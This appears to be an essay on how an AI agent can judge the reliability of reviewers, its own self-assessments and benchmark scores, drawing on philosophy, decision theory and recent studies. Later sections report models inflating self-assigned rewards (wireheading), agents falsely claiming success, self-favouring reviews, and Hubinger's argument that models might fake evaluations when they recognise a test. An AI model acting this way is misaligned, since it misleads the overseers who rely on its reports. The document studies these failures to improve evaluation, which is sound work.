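The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* calls an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from the same source. For example, someone who tests their eyesight has to use it to read the results. According to the encyclopedia, William Alston argued that people can support their trust in perception, memory and reasoning only with such arguments. In the paper that began the discussion, *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) nevertheless described his conclusions about the prospects for justifying this trust as mostly optimistic. Many later accounts of knowledge also allow people to learn from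 epistemically circular arguments.

Similarly, to compare the reviewer's verdicts with the engineer's, the coding agent has to read both sets correctly, record them accurately and count the matches. Any test of these basic abilities would rely on them.

Alston's argument explains why an agent may begin without proof that its reading and memory work, but it gives much less support for trusting the reviewer. A source needs unproved trust only when every possible check depends on it. The reviewer, like Roxanne's gauge, can be checked independently, since the agent could run the patch, ask the engineer, or wait for users to complain. The argument gives no reason to skip such checks. Circular support is also as available to bad sources as to good ones, so it can't help an agent choose between two reviewers.

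### The Löbian obstacle

For a system that reasons by formal proof, a theorem limits self-trust. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. If the system includes basic arithmetic, it can also express statements about its own proofs. Write □P for "the system can prove P". Trust in its own proofs would mean that the system can prove

□P → P ("if I can prove P, then P is true")

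for every statement P. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that the system can prove this only for statements P that it can already prove outright. The argument starts by supposing that the system proves □P → P for some P.

1. A method due to Kurt Gödel constructs a sentence G that is equivalent to □G → P, or "if I can prove G, then P".
2. If the system can prove G, it can also prove that it has proved G, and the two together give P. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □G → □P.
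3. Combining this with □P → P gives □G → P.
4. That is equivalent to G, so the system has now proved G.
5. It can therefore prove □G, and by step 3 it proves P.

If the system could prove □P → P for every P, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

This matters for an agent that plans to build a more capable successor. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call the study of reliable reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner "Vingean reflection". The agent can't foresee everything a smarter successor will do, so it needs a general argument. An obvious one is that the successor will act only after proving the action safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true. But if the successor uses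 the agent's own proof system, the agent can't prove the second claim, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The agent could prove the claim for a weaker system, but then each generation would have to reason with a weaker system than the last. It could also add the claim as a new axiom, but the resulting stronger system would again be unable to prove that whatever it proves is true.

Roxanne certifies her gauge too easily. Löb's theorem describes the opposite problem, in which a formal system can't prove itself sound even if it never makes a mistake. But the theorem applies to proof, and a coding agent that runs on a language model rarely proves anything about its actions. The agent can estimate from checked cases that a reviewer is right 90% of the time, which is a weaker claim than the one the theorem rules out.

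### When deferring improves decisions

An agent that can't prove its evaluator reliable may still expect to do better by following it. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that an agent defers to an evaluator if, for any decision, it would rather have the choice made with the evaluator's probabilities than with its own. They prove that deference in this sense is equivalent to total trust, the condition given earlier for handing over every decision to a helper. It is also equivalent to expecting the evaluator's estimates to be at least as accurate as the agent's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

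In the simplest case, the agent considers two possibilities equally likely, such as that a patch is correct and that it is faulty. The table compares an evaluator that deserves deference with one that doesn't.

| The patch is really | Agent's probability that it is correct | Good evaluator's | Bad evaluator's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Faulty | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If deploying a correct patch gains 1 and deploying a faulty one loses 1, the agent can expect 0 by deciding alone. It deploys only correct patches if it uses the good evaluator's figures, averaging 0.5, and only faulty ones if it uses the bad evaluator's, averaging −0.5. With any other gain and loss, the good evaluator's figures still do at least as well as the agent's own, because they are closer to the truth whether the patch is correct or faulty.

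The evaluator doesn't have to be well calibrated, as the earlier example of an underconfident rain forecaster showed. It can even be overconfident at times. *Local Trust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes such a forecaster, called Alice. In its example, when she gives rain a 75% chance, the listener should put it at 70%, but it rains on 75% of all the days when she gives 75% or more. If a bet costs 0.72 and pays 1 when it rains, someone who lets Alice decide will buy it on all those days and gain an average of 0.03 each time, even though the bet loses money on average on the days when she gives exactly 75%.

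A good average score is not enough to justify this kind of deference. Dorst and colleagues give a counterexample that can be adapted to patches. Suppose 40% of patches are correct. An evaluator gives 0.9 to half of all patches, of which 80% are correct, and 0.4 to the other half, none of which is correct. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.165. An agent that gives every patch 0.4 scores 0.24, so the evaluator is more accurate on average. But suppose the stakes make deploying a patch worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above 0.85. The agent would deploy half the patches if it used the evaluator's estimates and none if it used its own. Only 80% of the deployed patches work, so the agent loses by deferring. If the threshold were 0.5, it would gain. An agent can therefore have good reason to follow the same evaluator on low-stakes decisions but not on high-stakes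 ones.

These conditions all concern what the agent expects of the evaluator. If the agent wrongly believes that its reviewer resembles the good evaluator in the table, it will prefer to defer and will do worse as a result. The theorem specifies what an agent has to know about an evaluator before deferring, but the agent still has to learn this from checked cases.

Elga points out that deferring is more complicated when the agent knows something the evaluator doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but the listener has secretly been seeding the clouds. Instead of 5%, the listener should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding. The coding agent may also know something its reviewer doesn't, and the case is hard when that information is about how well the agent itself has reasoned.

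### Three views of a misleading warning

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, imagines an agent looking for security flaws in a software library. It concludes, by sound reasoning from the source code, that an attacker could exploit one function. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without pointing to a particular error. The warning is misleading in this case, but the agent cannot know that.

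The source code is evidence about the function. The warning is higher-order evidence, because it is about whether the agent reasoned well and only indirectly about the function. Agolli describes three views of what the agent should do.

- On defeat views, the warning removes the justification that the source code gave, so the agent should drop its conclusion.
- On the right-reason view, the agent should keep the conclusion and reject the judgment that its reasoning was bad, because that judgment is mistaken.
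- On level-splitting views, both attitudes can be justified together. The code supports the conclusion, while the warning supports the judgment that the conclusion is unjustified.

An agent that believes something while judging the belief unjustified is epistemically akratic. The best argument for the defeat view is that akrasia allows bootstrapping. An akratic agent could infer that its evidence must be misleading in this one case, and could dismiss every warning about its reasoning by citing the very conclusions the warning calls into question.

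A designer might hope to avoid the dispute by choosing whichever policy works best over many cases. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds a level-splitting view, yet she criticizes people who ignore credible warnings. Such warnings are usually right, so habitually heeding them works better than habitually ignoring them. Heeding only the accurate ones would work better still, but she doubts that people can do this, because they would have to respond to errors they hadn't noticed. Agolli asks whether an artificial agent could.

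### A thousand warned cases

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 warnings, each about a different one of its conclusions, and 90% of the warnings are correct. Then 900 of the conclusions are ill-founded, meaning they came from defective reasoning, and 100 are well-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion scores 1, keeping an ill-founded one scores −1, and giving up either kind scores 0.

Suppose also that the agent has an internal signal, such as a certain level of confidence, that is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones. The agent can use this signal to decide which conclusions to keep.

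| Policy | Well-founded kept | Ill-founded kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every warned conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every warned conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep only those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |

Without the signal, the agent should always defer to the warnings. With the signal, always deferring costs it 50 points.

The signal has to be very good for this to work. Let π be the share of warned conclusions that are well-founded, v the value of keeping one of those, and w the cost of keeping an ill-founded one. Keeping conclusions that have the signal beats giving them up when

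π × v × P(signal if well-founded) > (1 − π) × w × P(signal if ill-founded).

With π = 0.1 and v = w, the signal must be more than nine times as likely in a well-founded case as in an ill-founded one. In the example it is 19 times as likely. If it were present in 80% of well-founded cases and 10% of ill-founded ones, it would be only eight times as likely, and the agent would score 80 − 90 = −10. The required ratio rises as the warnings become more reliable. If they were right 99% of the time, the signal would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

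### How a reliable assessor can be wrong where it matters

Agolli then gives the agent a self-assessment, a separate process that judges whether each conclusion is justified. This process has no access to the signal. It uses its own evidence, such as a fallible check of the disputed step in the reasoning, and approves a conclusion if the step passes the check.

| Signal | Assessor | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
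|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The assessor approves 40 well-founded conclusions and rejects 880 ill-founded ones, so it is right in 920 of 1,000 cases. This accuracy might seem like an obvious reason for the agent to give it a veto.

But a veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the signal is present and the assessor rejects the conclusion. The assessor is wrong in most of those cases. The veto would discard 57 well-founded conclusions to remove 44 bad ones, and the score would fall from 50 to 37. The 836 easy rejections that make up most of the assessor's record are irrelevant, because the agent would have rejected those conclusions anyway.

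The figure of 920 is also less impressive than it looks, because an assessor that rejected everything would be right 900 times, and the signal alone sorts 950 cases correctly. Anyone deciding whether to let one process overrule another should therefore ask how often the first is right when the two disagree.

The conclusion about the veto depends on the scoring, as Agolli acknowledges. The disputed conclusions are well-founded 56% of the time, so keeping them is worthwhile only if an ill-founded one does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as a well-founded one does good. If it does twice as much harm, keeping every conclusion with the signal scores 95 − 90 = 5, while obeying the veto scores 38 − 2 = 36. If an agent's mistakes are very harmful, the assessor should have its veto, unless the agent can do something other than keep or drop a conclusion.

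Showing the assessor the missing signal would also settle the conflict. It would then approve the disputed conclusions, since more than half are well-founded. Evidence that the conclusions the agent keeps are usually well-founded would have a similar effect. Agolli argues that relying on such evidence would not be bootstrapping, because it would come from comparing the agent's past choices with the facts.

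### Whether any agent has such a signal

Nobody has shown that a current system contains the signal in this example. The signal would have to track whether the agent's reasoning was sound, influence which conclusions the agent keeps after a credible warning, and be unavailable to the agent when it assesses itself.

Agolli cites findings that make such an agent conceivable. Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal states of language models to detect wrong answers. For one model and one set of questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that models readily changed their answers after contrary advice when their internal confidence was low, but abruptly began to resist the advice once confidence passed a certain level. Both findings concern whether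 answers are correct, however, and a signal that tracked only correctness would also lead an agent to defend correct answers it had reached by bad reasoning.

The measured signals may also be too weak. The signal in the example has an AUROC of 0.95. With an AUROC of 0.85, and assuming the signal's values for well-founded and ill-founded conclusions follow bell curves of the same width, the best cut-off would let the agent keep about 22 of the 100 well-founded conclusions and 12 of the 900 ill-founded ones, for a score of about 11 instead of 50. An AUROC of 0.64 is among the better figures for the agents' own forecasts in the previous section, and at that level the agent would do best to give up almost every conclusion it was warned about.

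A proper test would use investigations that researchers already know to be sound or unsound, including some that reach true conclusions through bad reasoning and others that reach false conclusions through good reasoning. Agolli proposes that researchers then strengthen or weaken the candidate signal inside the model. If this changes which conclusions the agent keeps but not how it assesses them, the signal has the effect the argument requires. Until someone finds such a result, the policy argument for deferring to reliable warnings still holds for existing agents.

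### When a check is worth its cost

So far the agent could only keep a conclusion or give it up. Usually it can also check. Let q be the probability that a conclusion is well-founded, G the gain from reporting a well-founded one, L the loss from reporting an ill-founded one, and c the cost of a check that always finds the truth. The agent's options are then worth:

- reporting without a check: q × G − (1 − q) × L
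- checking, then reporting only if the conclusion is well-founded: q × G − c
- withholding the conclusion: 0

Checking beats reporting at once when (1 − q) × L > c, which means that the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. It beats withholding when q × G > c. Together these conditions give

c/G < q < 1 − c/L.

In Agolli's example, G and L are both 1 and a check lowers the payoff by 0.2, so the agent should check when q is between 0.2 and 0.8. The 101 disputed conclusions have a q of 0.56, so the agent should check them. The 39 that have both the signal and the assessor's approval have a q of 0.97, so the agent should report them without a check. The remaining conclusions are so unlikely to be well-founded that the agent should drop them without a check.

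The same rule applies to the patch that the reviewer scored at 0.9. Suppose a correct patch is worth 1, a faulty one is worth −2 because it would take down the live service, and an hour of the engineer's time is worth 0.1. The agent should ask for a check if q, the probability that the patch is correct, is between 0.10 and 0.95. Checking is the right choice even if the true figure is 0.3, so the agent doesn't need to know whether the reviewer's 0.9 is accurate. It would need much stronger evidence to skip the check, because it would have to establish that q is above 0.95. If a faulty patch were worth −20, the upper limit would be 0.995, and if it were worth only −0.1, no check would ever be worthwhile.

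Real checks make mistakes too. If a check passes a share f of ill-founded conclusions and rejects a share m of well-founded ones, its value becomes

q × (1 − m) × G − (1 − q) × f × L − c.

For a disputed conclusion, a check that wrongly passes 20% of bad conclusions and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones is worth about 0.22. A perfect check is worth 0.36 and no check 0.13, so the imperfect check is still better than none. But if the agent asks the same reviewer for the same verdict again, the second check passes everything the first one passed. Then f is 1 and m is 0, and the formula reduces to the value of reporting without a check, minus c, because the second check adds no information.

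### An adverse verdict as a reason to check

The assessor's rejections are useful even though they shouldn't decide what the agent keeps. The next table compares ways of reporting the 140 conclusions that have the signal. The last column doubles the loss from an ill-founded report.

| Policy | Score, loss of 1 | Score, loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Report all 140 unchecked | 50 | 5 |
| Withhold the 101 that the assessor rejects | 37 | 36 |
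| Check all 140 | 67 | 67 |
| Check only the 101 that the assessor rejects | 73.8 | 72.8 |

The agent does best when it checks after a rejection and acts on the result. Doubling the loss reverses the order of the two policies without checks but hardly affects the best one. An agent that can check therefore doesn't need to decide beforehand whether to trust its assessor or its signal more.

A rule that considers only the disagreement between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment can't determine whether the agent should defer to the assessment. Agolli contrasts the security agent with one that audits invoices. The auditing agent sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a client paid twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. Both agents show the same disagreement from the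 outside, but only the auditor should defer to its self-assessment.

Two groups of cases can have identical rates of warning, keeping and rejecting even though an assessor's veto would help in one and hurt in the other. Suppose each group contains 1,000 warned conclusions, of which 100 are well-founded, and in both groups the agent keeps 140 and the assessor rejects everything. In the first group, 95 of the 140 are well-founded, and in the second only 45 are. If each well-founded conclusion kept scores 1 and each unfounded one scores −1, a veto would lower the first group's score from 50 to 0 and raise the second's from −50 to 0.

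This is also a reason not to train an agent just to make its conclusions and assessments agree. The agent could learn to drop sound conclusions, or its assessor could learn to approve whatever the agent keeps. Either way, the developer would measure perfect agreement but could no longer use the assessor's rejections to tell which conclusions need checking.

Under Agolli's principle of Comparative Authority, a negative assessment is enough reason to scrutinize a conclusion, but the agent should have to withdraw the conclusion only if there is evidence that withdrawing conclusions on this basis improves its choices among those it would otherwise keep. The assessment can have more authority over actions than over beliefs. For example, an agent may reasonably keep believing that a function is vulnerable while marking the finding as contested and postponing any step it couldn't undo.

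The principle requires a fair amount of evidence. If the agent checked all 101 disputed conclusions and found 57 well-founded, the 95% lower bound on the true rate would be about 0.48, so it still couldn't be confident that the assessor is wrong in most disputes. If the proportion of well-founded conclusions stayed the same, the agent would need roughly 170 checked disputes, which would take about 1,700 warnings to accumulate. An agent that already checks every disputed conclusion before reporting it gathers this record without extra work, while one that always obeys or always ignores its assessor never gathers it.

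## What tests show about unverified scores

Agents and their developers rely on many scores that nobody has checked against outcomes. When researchers do check them, a large share prove unreliable, and the causes need different remedies.

### Rewarding an agent for its own grades

Suppose a developer has the coding agent grade each of its patches from 0 to 1 and trains it using the grade as the reward. The agent can get a higher reward by writing better patches or by grading itself more generously. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent interferes with the measurement of its reward instead of doing the task.

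Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a study that the UK AI Security Institute hosts, work out when wireheading pays. They assume that some action always produces the maximum reward of 1, that the agent can take it in any situation, and that honest work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1. With a discount factor of γ, an agent that always takes the manipulating action earns

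1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is the highest possible total. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is 1 − r, so every honest step loses reward, however patient the agent is. If r is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, constant manipulation is worth 10 and constant honest work at most 2.

They then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence news summaries. In one version, the model's grade for its own answer was its reward. In the other, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from comparing its answer with a reference. For summaries, grade inflation (the average grade minus the average accuracy) was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't. Both versions used the same prompt, so the difference of 0.37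 comes from the link between grade and reward. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 with the link and close to zero or negative without it.

On the summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When it was trained on an outside score instead, its accuracy was about 0.20. Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its own grades, so a model's good performance on a task doesn't show that its grades are accurate.

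Part of the 0.55 inflation that remained after the separation may come from how the study measured accuracy rather than from overconfidence. The study scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference, so a good summary that uses different words scores low.

Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and they could cheat just by writing a high number. Larger models might not cheat, or might do it more subtly. Africa and Ting also warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades even with no reward attached, for example to influence whether developers deploy it, but they didn't test this.

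### Leniency towards one's own work

Most agents that review their own work get no reward for a high grade, but they might still grade it too generously. This bias is difficult to measure, because a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used a corrected baseline to recalculate how strongly five models preferred their own answers to mathematics problems. The measured preference ranged from 16% to 47% before the correction and from −7% to 19% after it, though the three Qwen models still favoured their own answers.

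In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by keeping the work the same and changing only who seemed to have written it. They asked models to rate the correctness of code patches the models had written. When a patch appeared in a new conversation as a user's submission, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model had written the patch in its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The ratings rose mostly for faulty patches. Letting a model reason for longer didn't consistently help.

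When the models rated another model's code in the same position in the conversation, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A reviewer tested on a fixed collection of other people's patches will therefore look more reliable than it is when reviewing its own patches, so a developer could easily miss the problem. Moving the patch into a new conversation is an easy way to avoid it.

Stating in words that the model wrote the patch made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten, or 5% of the scale. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat larger effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models judge sets of story ideas picked from a common list, so writing style could not reveal which model had picked them. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own picks, after adjusting for quality and each judge's strictness.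 The same sets averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when labeled "your own selection" and 4.5 when credited to another model, whether or not the label was true. That difference is about 7% of the scale.

A reviewer can still be inaccurate without this leniency. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a study from Amazon, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models to accept or reject finished code without telling them who wrote it, and the models were right 53% of the time. The patches in Khullar's test were evidently much easier to judge, so the drop in AUROC there is more informative than the starting level of 0.99.

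A different model may review a draft better than the model that wrote it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), 71.6% of GPT-5.5's draft programs passed their tests. This rose to 84.5% when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts and to 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them. Review didn't help when Claude had written the draft. The reviewer sometimes replaced a working program with a broken one. The study can't show whether Claude's advantage as a reviewer came from its independence or from its skill.

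### Four checks on recorded passes

Benchmarks usually avoid self-grading by using a script to compare an agent's output with an expert's answer. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues at Centific Research tested how far such scores can be trusted. They examined the results of five agents, each built on a different model, on 108 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. They then ran 50 of the tasks five more times with every agent. The benchmark had recorded 84 passes on those 50 tasks, but only 19 (22.6%) cleared all four of the study's checks, and some of the others failed more than one.

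| Check | Passes that failed, of 84 | What the check asks |
|---|---|---|
| Re-grading | 34 | Does the grading script give the same verdict again? |
| Tracing | 31 | Did the answer come from visible work? |
| Claim | 7 | Is the agent's report of success true? |
| Repetition | 20 | Do five more runs agree with each other? |

Re-grading runs the benchmark's own script on the saved output. The script contradicted 23 of the recorded passes. The other 11 counted as failures only because the researchers couldn't confirm the result offline. A contradiction shows that the recorded pass can't be reproduced, but the agent's work may still have been good if, for instance, the saved files were incomplete. A matching verdict doesn't prove that the work was good either, because if the coding agent's tests accept patches that the owner would reject, they will accept them again.

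Tracing follows each value in the answer back to a command the agent ran or a file it read. A pass fails this check if a correct value has no such source, or if the agent copied it from the instructions when the task required a calculation. This happened in 22 of the 31 failures, and the other nine had no verdict. The researchers checked by hand all 63 such findings for two of the agents across the whole set of tasks, and agreed with every one. But a failure shows only that the record contains no computation. A guess would seldom match an answer the agent had never seen, so some of these values probably came from memory or unrecorded reasoning.

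A made-up value can also pass the tracing check. When the researchers planted correct answers in runs that had previously passed, the check caught 36 of 38 when the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 when a script had printed it.

The claim check compares the agent's final message with the re-graded result. A mismatch proves that the report was false, but not that the agent knew it was. Across the 97 tasks with a working grader, confirmed false claims of success ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's were exaggerations that involved no concrete defect. A fault in the grading script would affect both the re-graded result and the claim check.

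In the repetition test, a task is stable if all five new runs fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail). Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks were unstable. An unstable result shows that one run is a poor guide to the next, but the recorded pass may have been genuine. The test is also strict. On a task scored only as pass or fail, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets five matching results with a probability of 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or 0.59, so it fails the test 41% of the time.

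Five runs are also a small sample. Sonnet's results were unstable on 46% of the 50 tasks, but on only 25% in a separate round of repeats that covered 87 tasks, including those 50. Stable results can also contradict the recorded score. One of the 19 trusted passes had a recorded score of 1 but scored 0 on all five repeats. It cleared the check because the repeats agreed with each other.

The 22.6% figure is therefore the share of passes that the available evidence supports in every respect the researchers examined. The other passes were not necessarily false. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 recorded passes cleared the same checks, and most of the rest failed because of instability.

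The repeats also show that luck affects recorded results. On average, repeats of unstable passes scored lower than the original runs, and repeats of unstable failures scored higher. The average score over all tasks rose by at most 0.03. This resembles the optimizer's curse, but with lucky runs instead of lucky estimates. The coding agent can fairly estimate its success rate from its overall record of 60 fixes in 100, but it would overestimate its chance of fixing the same 60 bugs again if it judged by those successes alone.

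### Labels that follow their rules and still mislead

Developers also use automatic detectors to describe how an agent behaved, for example whether it checked its tools. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited several of these detectors in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. They gave agents school mathematics problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value 15% of the time. The researchers always knew the correct value.

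Suppose the calculator returns 29 when the right value is 30, and the agent uses 30 without comment. One detector correctly records that the error didn't spread. Another looks for a repeated calculation, finds none, and records that the agent didn't verify the result. Both detectors followed their rules, but someone reading the second label would wrongly conclude that the agent trusted its calculator. Agents silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the faults that the researchers could classify, depending on the model.

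The verification detector also recorded verification that hadn't happened. It counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs (83%), but the reviewer had found no verification in 75 of the 81, so a detector that always reported none would have agreed more often. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

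Better programming alone may not fix this. Two annotators who couldn't see the automatic labels also had a kappa of only 0.29 with each other on verification. People apparently don't share a clear idea of what counts as checking, and a detector can't identify it accurately unless its developers define it.

Failures outside the model can distort a score too. In a chemistry version of the test, one model scored 52% even without deliberately introduced tool errors. Many of its runs had ended because the server misread its requests for tools. On the runs the server handled correctly, the model scored 97%.

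### What a system can do and what it is disposed to do

The chemistry test also showed that a habit seen in one setting may not appear in another. On arithmetic, three models reran between 41% and 70% of the faulty calculations. On chemistry, where the numbers were too awkward to work out mentally, none of the five models tested ever reran one, though they were plainly able to. The share of wrong calculator results that went into later work rose from 11% on arithmetic to 63% on chemistry. The calculator's errors were somewhat different in the two tests, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

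The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger bases a wider argument on this difference in his 2023 essay *When can we trust model evaluations?*. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, while an alignment evaluation tests when it would try. For example, developers might want to know whether a model could copy itself to another computer and whether it ever would.

Either kind is easy to fake if developers only test the model and observe what it does, because a model that recognizes the test can choose whichever answer suits it. Developers can try to disguise the test, but the model could assume that every situation is a test until it sees evidence the developers couldn't fake. Hubinger cites an example from Paul Christiano, in which a model waits to see the factors of a number too large for anyone to have factored.

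Developers have a stronger way to test capabilities, which is to train the model on the task and see how well it learns. If the model is hiding an ability, training should reveal it. Training by reward can still fail if the model never attempts the successful action, because there is nothing to reward. Training on worked examples avoids this problem. To resist it, a model would have to control how training changes its own workings, which Hubinger expects to remain very difficult until AI is well beyond human ability.

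This method doesn't work for dispositions. Training a model to accept shutdown shows that it can learn to accept shutdown during training, but not what it would have done without that training or what it will do when it believes nobody is testing it. Hubinger hopes researchers will eventually judge dispositions by understanding a model's internal workings, but says nobody yet knows how to measure that understanding reliably.

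The argument is most worrying if a model tries to deceive its evaluators. Hubinger considers this quite likely in future systems, though others doubt it. But the calculator results involve no deception. Even with an honest model, good behaviour in a test is evidence about similar situations, so a developer has to judge how closely real use will resemble the test.

### Which check catches which error

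| Error | Check that can reveal it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky run | Repeat runs | Mistakes the agent makes every time |
| An answer without the work behind it | Tracing values to commands and sources | Invented values that a script prints |
| Leniency towards one's own work | Review in a new conversation | Faults the reviewer can't recognize |
| A test that measures the wrong thing | Later outcomes, such as users' complaints | Harm done before the outcome is known |
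| Good behaviour only under test | Monitoring in real use | Behaviour in situations that haven't arisen |

Passing one check does little to predict whether an agent will pass the others. Sediqin and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 5.5, which gave untraceable or copied answers on only 6% of tasks, the lowest rate of any agent in the study, but 12 of its 20 recorded passes were unstable. A developer would learn more from repeating its tasks than from tracing its answers. Tracing would be more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the tracing check on 12 of its 18 recorded passes and the repetition check on four.

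Later outcomes reveal the widest range of errors, because they don't depend on the agent's account of its work or on the original test. But mistakes can spread before those outcomes arrive. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, although passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code. Only 14% to 33% of the hidden tests that failed were passing again by the end of the chain.

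Even a little outside information helped. When the agents learned only that a request had failed verification and had one chance to repair the code, the share of chains they completed rose from 51% to 59%. Naming the failing test let them repair between a quarter and a half of their mistakes, compared with between a tenth and a third without it. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a previously working test broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points. An agent that acts on a correction therefore needs to have the repaired work checked too.
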